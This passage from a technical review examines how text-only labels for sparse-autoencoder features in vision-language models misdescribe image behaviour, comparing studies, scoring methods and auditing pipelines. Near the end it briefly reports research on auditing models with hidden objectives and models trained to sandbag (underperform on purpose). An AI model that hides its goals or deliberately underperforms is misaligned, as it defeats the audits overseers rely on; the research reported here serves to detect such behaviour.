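In other cases the label is for the wrong thing. Another feature responds to pictures of pugs and seems to track their distinctive faces, but its text summary is "umpire". Liao and colleagues present it as a visual feature, so the pictures are evidently the better guide to its meaning. An auditor searching the text labels would miss this feature when looking for dogs and be misled by it when looking for sport.

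Liao and colleagues took both examples from a modified SAE they designed, and they give no such pairs for the standard one. They use the two features to show how finely the SAE separates dog breeds, and mention the skyline and the umpire only in footnotes. Their figures don't show how many of the 539 disagreements at layer 5 involve half-labels and how many involve labels that are plainly wrong.

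Text labels can also be biased as a group, towards subjects people write about and away from how things look. Liao and colleagues collected the most common themes in the summaries at each layer. These are some of the words they list.

| Layer | From images | From text |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | fluffy, vehicle | assistant, helpful |
| 10 | airport, stadium | competitive, intensity |
| 15 | beak, torso, gothic, ornate | product, brand, athlete, child |
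| 20 | foot, head, mesh | theme, betrayal, biblical |

The words from images describe shapes, surfaces and places, while the words from text tend to describe roles, qualities and stories. "Assistant" and "helpful" may come from Qwen's default prompt, which describes the model as a helpful assistant, rather than from the captions. "Mesh" and "betrayal" have little in common, and the rate of agreement is about the same at layer 20 as at layer 5, although Liao and colleagues interpret the lists as a shift towards a shared, more abstract set of concepts in deeper layers.

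Yan, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Cross-Modal Alignment*, give individual examples of the same bias. They studied CLIP, which turns a picture and a caption into one vector each, and looked at the pictures and captions that most activated each of the 1,024 numbers in these vectors. One number was active on blue scenes with water, but some of its captions were about snow and winter. Another was active on pictures with repeating patterns. A few of its captions mentioned patterns, such as one about "tufted upholstery", but the captions had less in common than the pictures did. A third was active on captions with strong emotion, including "terrifying" and exclamation marks, while its pictures had no clear theme. An explainer given only the captions might label the first "winter", the second "furniture" and the third "strong emotion". Only the third label would be fair, and even that label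 would not help anyone predict which pictures activate the number.

These examples are more useful than the counts. Yan and colleagues measure the share of each feature's activity that comes from images. They call a feature image-dominant if its share is more than one standard deviation above the mean, text-dominant if it is more than one below, and cross-modal otherwise. Their table lists 426 image-dominant, 554 text-dominant and 44 cross-modal features, yet their text calls the cross-modal group the majority. The counts also can't follow from the stated rule. To balance 554 values that far below the mean, the 426 high values would have to average well over one standard deviation above it, which would make the overall spread larger than one standard deviation.

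Removing either group also lowered accuracy only slightly more than removing equally many numbers at random. Without the image-dominant group, accuracy at classifying images fell from 77.6% to 75.0%, compared with 75.7% after random removals. Without the text-dominant group, accuracy on text fell from 71.3% to 68.3%, compared with 69.3% after random removals. The groups seem to differ, but most of the numbers probably carry some of both kinds of information.

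### Human ratings at different depths

*Line of Sight* describes a smaller test with people in place of the AI judge. The researchers sampled 25 SAE features at each of five layers of LLaVA-NeXT 7B, from layer 8 to layer 24. For each feature, expert raters looked at images and text from every level of activity. They described the images and the text separately, or said they saw no pattern, then decided whether their two descriptions matched.

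The share of features with matching descriptions rose with depth. With only 25 features per layer, a share near one half would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points, so the figure for any single layer is unreliable. The trend is more believable because the share also rose with depth for individual neurons, which the raters judged in the same way.

The case for text labels also predicts it, since Venhoff and colleagues found that visual tokens fit text features better in deeper layers. But the visual tokens may matter least in those layers. In *Line of Sight*, setting all the visual tokens to zero at a single early layer made the model's descriptions incoherent, but doing so at a layer after layer 12 barely affected their coherence. Steering the visual tokens also had less effect in later layers. *Line of Sight* concludes that information about the image has moved to the text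 tokens by then.

A coherent description can still be wrong about the picture, so the first test doesn't prove that visual tokens are useless in the late layers. If the conclusion is right, though, text labels describe visual tokens best where the model hardly uses them. An auditor studying how the picture affects the answer would have to examine visual tokens in the early layers, where text labels fit worst, or the words that come after the image.

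The same researchers tested whether directions for words can change what the model recognises in an image. For pairs of object classes, they subtracted the direction for one class name from the direction for the other and added the result to the visual tokens. They tried word directions from the model's output vocabulary and from its internal activations on the words. Neither kind did better than a random direction, while directions calculated from pictures worked well. After the researchers steered a picture of hay bales on a farm towards "pizza", for example, the model described a picnic.

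This is evidence against the idea that a word and a picture of the same thing share one direction. Feucht and colleagues did make successful edits with words, such as the one that turned an ant into an iPod, but they first translated the words' directions into the form that visual tokens use. The model may well use the same concepts for text and images, even though the directions differ.

### One concept in two directions

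In *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026), Lee, Kwon and colleagues measured how far apart such directions are. Using CLIP and three similar models, they trained one SAE on the image vectors and another on the caption vectors. For each of 65 kinds of object, such as elephants, they found the feature in each SAE that best picked out that object and compared the two features' directions.

The average cosine distance was 0.511, which corresponds to an angle of about 61 degrees. That distance is roughly halfway between identical directions, at 0, and unrelated directions, which are close to 1 in such a large space. Even two SAEs trained on the same data never learn exactly the same directions, but Lee and colleagues found that image–text pairs were further apart than pairs from two image SAEs or two text SAEs.

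When one SAE learns from both images and text, this distance gives it a reason to split a concept into two features. Suppose $\phi$ is the image direction for elephants, $\psi$ is the text direction, both have length 1, and $\rho$ is their cosine similarity. The best single direction for both lies halfway between them. With $\rho = 0.489$, a feature with that direction would fail to rebuild the following share of the squared length of either one:

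$$\frac{1-\rho}{2} = \frac{0.511}{2} \approx 0.26$$

An SAE could use separate features for elephants in text and elephants in images without losing reconstruction accuracy. Lee and colleagues prove, for a simplified SAE in which each concept is rarely present, that training for accurate reconstruction leads to two such features per concept if there are at least twice as many features as concepts. An explainer that reads only text would then label the text feature but have no examples for the image feature.

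An SAE with too few features has to merge some directions, and it tends to merge those that are close together, which may belong to different concepts. This may be why one feature combines pugs with umpires, although nobody has traced its origin.

Lee and colleagues also matched each image feature from the separate SAEs with the text feature that tended to be active on the captions of the same images. When they used the matched features to find the right caption for a picture, the first choice was correct 16.0% of the time, up from 6.1% with a single SAE for both text and images. A text label could be copied to the matching image feature, though the researchers didn't try this. Finding the matches would still require images with captions.

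Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-Language Model Embedding Spaces*, also found that features divide by type of input. They trained SAEs with 4,096 features on four models of the same kind as CLIP. For each feature, they measured how much of its average activity $z_i$ comes from images:

$$\text{ModalityScore}_i = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{image}}[z_i] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{text}}[z_i]}$$

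Nearly all the heavily used features scored close to 0 or 1, so they responded almost exclusively to text or to images. Yet many of their directions separated images from text poorly. Papadimitriou and colleagues attribute this to the SAE's Top-K step, which keeps only the largest values. If captions match a direction slightly better than pictures do, the captions may pass the cut-off while the pictures always fall just short. The feature then appears to respond only to text, even though pictures match its direction almost as well.

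Their SAEs also learned more features that respond only to text when captions made up more of the training data. The most heavily used features changed little between training runs that differed only in their random starting point. The top 512, which accounted for 99% of all activity, had directions with an average similarity of 0.92. Across all 4,096 features, the average similarity was 0.16, so the rarer and more specific features mostly differed from one run to the next.

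Liao and colleagues found several times as many image-only features as text-only ones, and their training data may help to explain why. They trained their SAE on images with one-sentence captions, and an image produces far more tokens than a sentence does. In a similar dataset of images with short questions, about 90% of the tokens were visual. Their SAE was therefore probably trained mostly on image tokens, and a different mix of data would give different shares of image-only and text-only features.

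### Training features to be shared

If the SAE's own training divides the features, different training might unite them. Dhimoïla and colleagues added a term that rewards the SAE for using the same features for a picture and its caption:

$$L = L_{\text{SAE}} - \beta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} z_i^{\text{image}} \cdot z_i^{\text{text}}$$

Here $L_{\text{SAE}}$ is the ordinary loss, $b$ is the number of image–caption pairs in a batch, and $z_i^{\text{image}}$ and $z_i^{\text{text}}$ are the feature activities for pair $i$, scaled to length 1. The weight $\beta$ was only about 0.0001, but most of the resulting features responded to both images and text in the six CLIP-like models tested. For CLIP, the share of variation the SAE could reconstruct fell only slightly, from 85.9% to 83.7%. For the other models, it changed by about one point at most.

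Dhimoïla and colleagues looked at the images and captions that most activated the shared features and found the same meaning in both, such as a colour, an object or an action. This is the best evidence that a suitable SAE could make text labels more reliable for images. But they report this as an observation and don't say how many features matched. Their measurements show only that the features are active on both images and captions, which is also true of the pug feature.

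How well the method works may depend on the type of SAE. When Lee and colleagues added the same term to a different type, 4.7% of pictures were matched with the right caption, compared with 6.1% without the term. They argue that a shared feature blurs two distinct directions, but Dhimoïla and colleagues lost little accuracy, which suggests that the blurring need not be serious.

Liao and colleagues' modified SAE discourages a feature from being active in several separate regions of an image. Whether this makes features more consistent also depends on the measure. At layer 15, it raised agreement between the two summaries from 32.2% to 34.8%, which Liao and colleagues present as an improvement in consistency. But the share of features with both summaries fell from 68.1% to 40.4%, and the share with only an image summary rose from 27.2% to 58.1%. By the calculation used above, a text summary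 fits only 14% of the features with an image summary, down from 23%. Cleaner visual features may be easier to label from images but harder to label from text.

### Features that change when a model learns to see

Labels can also go out of date, because developers often continue to train the language model after they connect it to a vision encoder, and this can change what its features represent. Naghashyar, Batra and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Multimodal Fine-Tuning*, looked for such changes in LLaVA-MORE, which combines CLIP's vision encoder with Llama 3.1 8B. They started with SAEs trained on the original Llama's activations on text and continued to train them on LLaVA-MORE's activations for 50,000 questions about images. Each feature kept its place in the dictionary, so they could compare its direction before and after this training.

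Using only the text tokens hardly moved the directions at any layer. With only the visual tokens, the directions in the early layers rotated a long way, while those in the deeper layers stayed close to where they started. To reconstruct visual tokens in the early layers, the SAE had to replace many of the directions that text labels describe.

The researchers then found that about 5% of more than a million features had turned sharply and were also active on questions about images. This figure depends on thresholds the researchers chose, so it doesn't estimate how many features changed. They defined "sharply" as being in the quarter of features that had turned the most, so a quarter would qualify however little the model had changed. They measured activity only on text tokens, so the 5% are features for the words in questions about images, not for the image patches.

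Some of these features clearly affect the model's answers. One responds to questions about whether one object is above another. When Naghashyar and colleagues removed its direction from the text tokens, accuracy on such questions fell by 15.5 percentage points, while accuracy on general questions about images fell by 0.1 points. Removing features for relations such as "below", "left of" and "beside" reduced accuracy on the matching questions by 8 to 13 points.

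They had GPT-4o-mini write new labels for some of the features but did not compare these with labels from the original Llama. A feature's direction can rotate without its meaning changing. Some of the rotation could also come from the new data, because short questions about images are unlike the text the original SAEs were trained on.

The risk is greatest when researchers label features in a language model and then apply the labels to a vision-language model built on it, as Chen and colleagues did with Gemma-2B. Gemma Scope 2 largely avoids this because its SAEs for the larger models were trained on versions of Gemma 3 that already accept images.

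### Why the studies disagree

The studies use different models and SAEs, and they also measure different things.

| Study | Where the features come from | What counts as shared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, layers 5–20 | An AI judge scores two summaries above 0 | 29–33% of features with both summaries |
| *Line of Sight* | LLaVA-NeXT 7B, layers 8–24 | Raters find that their two descriptions match | Share rises with depth |
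| Papadimitriou and colleagues | Four models like CLIP | The feature is active on both images and text | Very few of the heavily used features |
| Dhimoïla and colleagues | Six models like CLIP, SAE trained to share features | The feature is active on both images and text | Most features |
| Lee and colleagues | Four models like CLIP, separate SAEs for images and text | The directions are the same | About halfway between shared and unrelated |
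| Naghashyar and colleagues | LLaVA-MORE, all layers | Text directions stay in place when the SAE trains on visual tokens | Mostly in deeper layers |

How a study defines a shared feature affects the result most. At layer 5 of Qwen2.5-VL, 77% of the features with a summary have a theme in both images and text, but only 23% have the same theme in both. A study that counted only whether features are active in both would conclude that most are shared. Whether features point in the same direction is a separate question, because two features can represent the same concept and point in different directions.

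Differences in SAE design probably explain part of the contrast between Liao and colleagues and *Line of Sight*. Liao and colleagues' SAE has 114,688 features, with 256 active on each token. The SAEs in *Line of Sight* have about 32,000, with an average of five active. When 256 features must be active on every patch, many of them may be only loosely related to what the patch shows. More features would then have an image summary unrelated to their text. A larger dictionary also makes it easier for one concept to be split between two features.

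Findings also differ between models, even when they share a language model. Kravets and colleagues found that visual tokens in Llama 3.1 8B never came to fit its text features without VISTA, while Naghashyar and colleagues found that directions for visual tokens in LLaVA-MORE, built on the same Llama model, stay close to the text directions in deeper layers. Kravets and colleagues kept the language model frozen, whereas LLaVA-MORE's was also trained on images, which may have brought its visual and text directions closer together. The four studies of single features in CLIP and similar models are also limited because those models process pictures and captions in separate encoders. Their features therefore have less opportunity to merge than features in a language model, where visual tokens and words pass through the same layers.

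### The comparison that is missing

None of these studies labelled the same features once from text and once from images and then scored both labels on new images. Liao and colleagues came closest, but they compared their text and image summaries only with each other. The two summaries can agree when both are wrong, or disagree because only the image summary is wrong.

A direct test could use Gemma 3 12B with the SAEs from Gemma Scope 2, and Qwen2.5-VL with an SAE trained on both images and text. Researchers would run each model on a large set of images and draw 1,000 features per layer from those active on enough of the images. Choosing features by their activity on text would leave out many that are active on images.

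The same vision-language model should write all the labels, so that differences in ability between models don't affect the result. For each feature, it would write one label from web text and chats, one from captions, one from images, and one from images and text together, using the same number of examples each time. Comparing the first two labels would show how much the label depends on the subject of the text, and comparing the caption and image labels would show how much it depends on seeing the image.

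A scorer that doesn't know where a label came from would then use it to predict which new images activate the feature. Meissen and colleagues' test, with up to 100 active and 100 inactive images, would work here if the active images covered all levels of activity and some of the inactive images looked similar to them. The researchers would also score labels taken from other features, to measure how well a wrong label scores by chance. People should check a sample, particularly for colours, where AI judges have accepted far more labels than people have.

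If the web-text labels predicted new images nearly as well as the image labels, there would be little reason to use an explainer that sees images. If they did no better than labels from other features, they would be useless for images. A mixed result seems more likely, in which text labels work for common objects but fail for textures, colours and layout. With 1,000 features per layer, a share of around 24% would have a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether text labels improve with depth.

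## Whether labels and scores reveal that images were left out

Until someone runs that comparison, anyone who looks up a feature has only its label and, in some cases, a score. A label such as "cloud computing" doesn't show whether the explainer saw any images. A score could reveal the problem only if the scorer tested the label on images.

### A score based on text alone

When the explainer and the scorer both see only text, the score can show that a label is wrong about the feature's behaviour on text, but not that it is wrong about images. Adding more text snippets only makes the text score more precise.

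An invented example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a feature is active on writing about cloud computing and on photographs of the sky, and its label is "cloud computing". With text, the scorer accepts 95% of the active cases and rejects 95% of the inactive ones. With images, it accepts only 10% of the active cases and rejects 98% of the inactive ones. Neuronpedia's formula, which averages the two shares, gives:

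$$\text{Score}_{\text{text}} = \frac{0.95 + 0.95}{2} = 0.95 \qquad \text{Score}_{\text{image}} = \frac{0.10 + 0.98}{2} = 0.54$$

The image score is barely above the 0.5 that a scorer would get by rejecting every picture. But someone who sees only the text score would think the label was excellent.

Mixing images into the test helps only if there are enough of them. If images make up four fifths of both the active and the inactive cases, the scorer accepts 27% of the active cases and rejects 97.4% of the inactive ones, so the combined score is about 0.62. If images make up only one fifth of each, the score is 0.87, which still looks good.

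An uneven mix of text and images can hide the problem completely. Suppose a researcher takes an existing text test and replaces the inactive snippets with random photographs. The scorer then accepts 95% of the active cases and rejects 98% of the inactive ones, for a score of 0.965. This is higher than the score for text alone or images alone, although the test includes images.

### The same labels tested in other languages

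The closest controlled test of labels on inputs other than those they were based on uses languages instead of images. Karne took Gemma Scope 2 features from four layers of Gemma 3 27B, with their Neuronpedia labels, and checked whether the features stayed active when the same sentence appeared in another form.

The test used 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. Serbian is useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a program can convert one into the other without changing a word. Karne selected features that were active on both an English sentence and a reworded Russian version of it, so these features probably responded to meaning. A language model then removed features whose labels described spelling, grammar or a particular language.

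The table shows how often the remaining features were inactive on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English, reworded | Russian | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the features missed the Serbian versions about four times as often as the reworded English ones, and missed Cyrillic 1.35 times as often as Latin. One feature labelled "Olympic athletes" was active on a sentence about a Polish skier in English, Russian and Latin-script Serbian but not in Cyrillic-script Serbian, which a reader would not expect from the label.

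The fourfold difference is probably an overestimate. Karne selected the features partly because they were active on the original English sentences, which gives the reworded English versions an advantage. The comparison between the two Serbian scripts is fairer, because Karne used neither to select the features. The features also responded to most of the Serbian sentences, but were inactive on unrelated sentences 77–96% of the time.

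The experiment mainly tests the features, since the miss rates hardly depend on what the labels say. Karne got nearly the same results without removing any features based on their labels. The labels matter more in a manual check of 60 misses. In 92% of these cases, the label at least partly fitted the feature's top examples, but the labelled concept was present in only 58% of the missed sentences.

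In the other 42%, the feature had been active on English and Russian sentences that did not contain its labelled concept. A good test on English text could have caught this error. The 58% are more worrying because the label fits the sentence but the feature is inactive. But Karne did the check alone and measured activity only at the last token of each sentence, so some of these features may have been active earlier in the sentence.

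The same problem should affect images, since the labels come from the same source. But the miss rates can't be used as estimates for images. Gemma Scope 2's SAEs were trained on text, which may have included some Serbian, but not on visual tokens. Karne also counted only cases where a feature was unexpectedly inactive. With images, a feature can be active on something unrelated, as when the one labelled "pomeranian dog" responded to city skylines.

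A sentence also can't be converted exactly into a photograph, the way Serbian text can be converted between its two scripts. The nearest equivalent would be to show the model pictures of Karne's sentences in print, which would keep the wording the same and change only whether it arrives as text or as an image. This would test how features respond to writing in pictures, but not how they respond to pictures of dogs or skies.

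### Asking a model what it is missing

An easier check would be to ask the explainer whether the text is enough, or whether seeing images would change its label. In *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026) tested how well vision-language models answer such questions about their own work.

Researchers gave ten models a task with one of its two inputs missing. Each model answered, predicted what it would answer with both inputs, and stated whether the input it had was sufficient. The researchers then supplied both inputs and checked whether the answer changed.

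In one task, the models named a film's genres from its plot summary and its poster. Two other tasks were mathematical problems that appeared both as text and as a picture, with the same information in each. In the fourth, the models answered questions about a driving scene from six camera views, split into two sets of three.

Ten models, four tasks and two possible missing inputs gave 80 settings. In 78 of them, answers changed more often than the models had predicted, and in the other two no answers changed. The table gives the median for each task. The last column gives the share of changed answers for which the model had flagged its input as insufficient.

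| Task | Predicted to change | Actually changed | Changes with a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film genres | 9.6% | 70.1% | 13.9% |
| Odd and even functions | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.0% |
| Maximum flow in a graph | 0.0% | 34.4% | 0.0% |
| Driving scenes | 1.8% | 28.7% | 58.6% |

The film task is the most similar to labelling, because the summary and the poster contain different information. In that task, the models seldom flagged their input as insufficient, but when they did, the answer changed a median of 78% of the time.

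Part of the gap may come from the instructions, which told the models that repeating their answer was fine if the missing input would add nothing. Javadov and colleagues tried four other wordings with two of the models. Removing this statement raised the predicted rate for films from 10.3% to 32.0%, but across all the new wordings, answers still changed more often than predicted in 52 of 64 settings. The film result doesn't depend much on small differences between lists of genres, since 62.9% of the answers still changed when the researchers ignored those differences.

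If explainers behave the same way, a reply that the text is enough should be treated as weak evidence, but a reply that it isn't enough would be a good reason to look at images. Explainers may do even worse, because these models were at least asked about the missing input. Neuronpedia gives its explainer lists of tokens and short texts, which may contain no hint that the subject model accepts images.

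Javadov and colleagues did not test label writing, and most of the models ran without extended reasoning. A changed answer is also not necessarily a better one. But their method would work for labels if researchers labelled a few hundred features from text, added images, labelled them again and counted how many labels changed in meaning. They would also need to repeat the labelling with text alone, since some labels would change anyway.

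### Scores that depend on other models

A scorer that uses images would catch the worst errors, such as "cloud computing" for pictures of the sky. But the common image scores all rely on another model to find, match or draw what the label describes, so a correct label can score badly if that model fails.

The segmentation overlap score (IoU) that Zhang and colleagues used works best for things with an outline, such as train tracks. A slight blur or a tilted camera has no such outline. For the label "red", the segmentation model might outline every red object in the picture, even though the feature is active on only one.

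Overlap scores are also hard to compare between experiments. Zhang and colleagues report an average overlap of 0.20 for their main SAE at layer 25, but 0.31 in a smaller test of 100 features from a different SAE at the same layer, so a fixed pass mark would mean something different in each experiment.

The CLIP score favours things that captions usually mention. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the feature's own images score higher than random ones by 5.8 points for object labels, 2.5 for textures and only 0.7 for colours. Colour labels also have the highest score on random images, perhaps because a word like "blue" fits many pictures.

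Lanza and colleagues average the scores from CLIP and ALIGN, which reduces errors that only one of the models makes. But both models learned from images paired with text, so both are likely to be weak at detecting properties that such text leaves out.

Ferrando and colleagues generated pictures with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. Such pictures help only if the generator can draw the property the label describes. Given the label "badly cropped photographs", it may produce well-composed ones. It can also add things the label doesn't mention, as with the bird and the branches.

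All three scores are therefore better at detecting a wrong object than a missing colour, texture or camera angle. This is a serious weakness for checking text-only labels, because text tends to leave out the same properties. A low score for a colour label may mean that the label is wrong or that the scoring model is poor at colours.

Chiaburu and colleagues use captions of image squares for scoring, and these captions can leave out the same properties. The explanations in their study mostly use generic words. The score does depend on the right captions, since with one SAE it averaged 0.35 but fell to −0.01 when the researchers shuffled the captions.

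The comparison with people is encouraging but small. People and the language model each predicted a feature's activity across the same pictures, and their scores correlated at 0.62. The test covered only 14 pictures and two features, for branches and water, which are both easy to put into words. With so little data, the true correlation could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.87.

Chiaburu and colleagues then compared the caption-based score with six standard measures for 27 combinations of SAE, vision encoder and dataset. The SAEs recovered 89–99% of the variation in the original vectors, but their average caption-based scores ranged from only 0.02 to 0.43. The caption-based score did not correlate strongly with any of the other measures, including the monosemanticity score, which measures how similar the images that activate a feature are to one another. These are averages for whole SAEs, so the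 measures could still agree on individual features, but the results show that a good result on one measure can't be used in place of a result on another.

### Comparing scores with random features

Disagreement between scores doesn't show which of them is wrong. One way to check a score is to apply it to features that should be meaningless. If those features score as well as real ones, the score doesn't show that training found anything meaningful.

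In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the text model Gemma-2-2B while keeping some parts random. In one version, each feature's decoder direction had to stay close to its random starting point. GPT-4o-mini labelled 200 features from each SAE using up to 15 top examples, then used each label to sort 50 active and 50 inactive texts. It sorted them correctly 88% of the time on average with labels for the partly random SAE, and 90% with labels for the fully trained one.

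The labels may still have been right, because the test measures when a feature is active. That depends mainly on the encoder, which in this version could still learn. With a random encoder, which is a harder test of the score, only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the score can detect when a feature's activity has no clear pattern. But even a high score doesn't show that the feature's direction has any meaning in the model.

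For images, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and random SAEs on CLIP only by eye, looking at the pictures that activated each SAE's features. Some trained features at layers 3 and 9 had a clearer theme than the random ones, but many at layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous.

In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) scored trained SAEs, an untrained SAE and random activity on photographs of birds and everyday scenes. The monosemanticity score was about the same for all three, which may help explain why it didn't correlate with the caption-based score. Another measure, which compares which images an SAE and the original model treat as similar, was higher for the untrained SAE than for the trained ones.

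Their own first score does not use another model to name the concept. Instead, it uses lists people had already made of what each photograph shows, including 312 possible attributes for the birds, such as wing colour or breast pattern. For each attribute, the method finds up to three features that together are active on the photographs with that attribute. Trained SAEs scored clearly higher than untrained and random ones.

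As with old age and white beards, a feature can still match an attribute that merely tends to appear in the same pictures. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image editor to change one attribute at a time, such as a solid belly to a striped one, and checked which features responded:

$$\text{TAPAScore} = \Delta_{\text{add}} - \Delta_{\text{rem}}$$

Here $\Delta_{\text{add}}$ is the average change in how often the features matched to the new attribute are active, and $\Delta_{\text{rem}}$ is the same average for the attribute that the edit removed. Suppose the features for stripes are active on 10% of the pictures before the edit and 70% after it, and the features for solid bellies are active on 80% before and 30% after. The score is then $0.6 - (-0.5) = 1.1$. The score was close to zero for untrained and random features.

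The two scores can move in opposite directions. For one type of SAE trained on the bird photographs, matches to the attributes improved as the dictionary grew, but the response to the edits peaked early and then fell sharply. Many of the extra matches may have been coincidences.

Klotz and colleagues match features to existing annotations and don't score written labels. A feature for blur would have no match if nobody had recorded which photographs were blurred. The edits could test written labels too. If a feature labelled "striped belly" stays active after the stripes are removed, the label is probably wrong. This test would be particularly useful for colours and patterns, where the CLIP score is weakest, but it requires an editor that can make the change, and people had to check the edited pictures.

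### Separate scores and a record of the evidence

The simplest improvement is to score every label separately on text and on images and publish both scores. In the invented example, 100 active and 100 inactive images would give the image score of 0.54 a margin of error of about three percentage points, which is more than precise enough to reveal the problem.

The test images should be chosen using the feature's activity. A search for pictures that fit the label "cloud computing" would return server rooms and miss the pictures of the sky that activate the feature. Server rooms are still useful as inactive cases, because a scorer using this label would wrongly predict that they activate the feature, which would lower the label's score. For comparison, the entry should also give the score of another feature's label on the same images.

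Some features will be active on too few images for a reliable score. The entry should then say "not tested" and give the number of images tried, because a blank could mean that nobody tested the feature on images or that it doesn't respond to them.

Each label also needs a record of what the explainer received. For the invented feature, a complete entry might look like this.

| Entry | Value |
|---|---|
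| Label | Cloud computing |
| SAE training data | Text only |
| Explainer's evidence | 20 text snippets and 10 promoted words; no images or captions |
| Text score | 0.95, from 100 active and 100 inactive snippets |
| Image score | 0.54, from 100 active and 100 inactive images |
| Image score with another feature's label | 0.50 |
| Explainer, scorer and date | Names and versions of both models; date of labelling |

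The date and versions matter because labels can change. Karne notes that Neuronpedia's programming interface gives no version or date for a label. Karne saved copies of the labels so that others could repeat the study.

Adding the record takes almost no extra work, because the pipeline already has the information when it writes the label. Image scores are more expensive, since someone has to run the subject model on many pictures and pay for a scorer that can see them. Labels without an image score could still carry the record, and readers would know from "no images" that the label is untested on pictures.

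## What an audit built on text labels can miss

Anyone who doubts a single label can look at the inputs that activate the feature. But auditors searching a whole model for hidden or unwanted behaviour use labels to decide which features to look at. They may never look at a feature with the wrong label, and the audit's results will not show that they missed it.

Audit tools often show more than the label. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) gives auditors a description of each feature, examples that activate it, data from the decoder and the results of interventions. But if all the examples are text, neither they nor the label will show how the feature responds to images.

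### Searching for a visual concept

The LessWrong post *paper highlights march 25* summarises an experiment in which teams looked for an objective that researchers had hidden in a language model. In a later comparison of eight techniques, analysing data and analysing SAE features were the most effective, but keyword searches worked only for people who knew what to look for. Searching the text labels of a vision-language model's features may fail even with the right keyword.

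Suppose an auditor searches text labels for every feature that responds to pictures of handguns, and the dictionary contains 50 of them. In Liao and colleagues' results, a text summary fits the images for about 24% of features at layer 5. If that rate holds for handgun features, and the search finds every label that fits, the auditor will find about 12 of the 50 and miss about 38.

The search will also return features that don't respond to pictures of handguns. Only 28% of the features with a text summary at that layer (224 of 812) have an image summary that agrees with it. At that rate, the 12 correct features would be among about 43 results. The other 31 would respond to writing about handguns, but either to pictures of something else or to no clear kind of picture.

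The average probably understates the share of fitting labels for handguns, which people often write about, and overstates it for something like a tilted camera. How much the misses matter depends on the purpose of the search. An auditor who wants to know whether the model recognises handguns needs only one correct result. If just five features responded to handguns, and each had an independent 24% chance of a fitting label, the search would find none of them about 25% of the time ($0.76^5$). Labels from the same text are likely to fail together, so the real chance could be higher. Stopping the model from recognising handguns may require finding nearly all the features, so 38 misses would probably make the attempt fail.

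If the SAE has split a concept into separate image and caption features, the search will also miss the image feature. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) presents MP-SAE, an alternative SAE that learns many more features active on both images and captions. MP-SAE would make the search more complete if these features also mean the same thing in images as in captions.

### Dropping features without a good label

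To save time, an auditor may ignore features that have no label or whose label scores poorly. If the labels come from text, visual features are the most likely to be ignored. By Liao and colleagues' figures, 19% of the features with an image summary at layer 5 have no text summary, and 29% at layer 20, so an auditor who ignored features without a text label would miss all of these.

A minimum score can have the same effect. For example, a feature might respond to pictures of cracked surfaces and also be weakly active on a few unrelated words. A text-only explainer would probably write a vague label for the words, and the label would score close to 0.5. An auditor who keeps only labels above 0.7 would drop this feature but keep one for legal contracts, which would pass easily. The remaining features would mostly be those with a clear pattern in text, however important the others are to the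 model.

Some visual information is missing before this stage because the dictionary has no direction for it. In *SAE-V*, Lou, Li and colleagues (2025) compared SAEs trained on text with SAEs trained on mixed images and text. For Chameleon-7B and Anole-7B, which turn images into tokens much like words, the text-trained SAE did worse than setting all the activations to zero. In Chameleon, it activated an average of 24,758 features at once, compared with 50 for the SAE trained on both. The text-trained SAE failed less severely on LLaVA-NeXT-7B, which has a projector like most of the models discussed here, but the SAE trained on both still rebuilt that model's activations better.

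Auditors can rely less on labels by choosing features by their activity. Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, describe a method that starts with the features whose activity changes most after a problematic fine-tuning. This method could select a visual feature without using a label, provided the comparison included images.

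Someone still has to work out what the chosen features mean. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examines the most active features in language models that researchers had trained to underperform on purpose. Suspicious features appeared more often in these models than in an ordinary one, Llama 3.3 70B. But the researchers disagreed about how useful SAEs would have been to auditors who didn't know which models were underperforming, and warned that an innocent model might also look suspicious.

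### Reading a circuit diagram

A circuit diagram shows how features influence one another and the model's answer. Yang, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Tracing in Vision–Language Models*, made such diagrams for Gemma 3 4B. They used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to reproduce what part of a layer does to its input instead of rebuilding the input. The influence of feature $s$ on a later feature $t$ is:

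$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}$$

Here $a_s$ is the activity of feature $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ measures how strongly a change in that activity affects feature $t$ for the given input. A diagram can contain over a thousand features, so people group those with similar functions and read the result as a short series of steps. If the labels come only from text, they may put a visual feature in the wrong group or in none.

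Yang and colleagues had human experts examine the images and text that most activated each feature, along with maps of the vision encoder's attention, rather than rely on text labels. The general collection of images was not always enough. For a picture of a sea otter, adding 30 more sea otter photographs made the features much easier to interpret.

A picture of a hand with six fingers is the best example of what images add. When asked how many fingers there were, the model answered five. Yang and colleagues found no feature in the diagram for six or for six objects. Instead, a feature for the appearance of a hand was linked to features for the number five, which led to the answer. The score for "6" was no higher than the scores for unrelated digits such as 7. Yang and colleagues suspect that the vision encoder did not represent the sixth finger properly, or that the model ignored it.

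With text labels alone, a reader would probably have seen features labelled "five" leading to the answer "5" and might have concluded that the model had counted. The hand feature seems to be visual, so it might have had no text label, or one about numbers. Nobody has relabelled the circuit from text to check this. A simple test with more pictures of unusual hands would have revealed the mistake, though not its cause.

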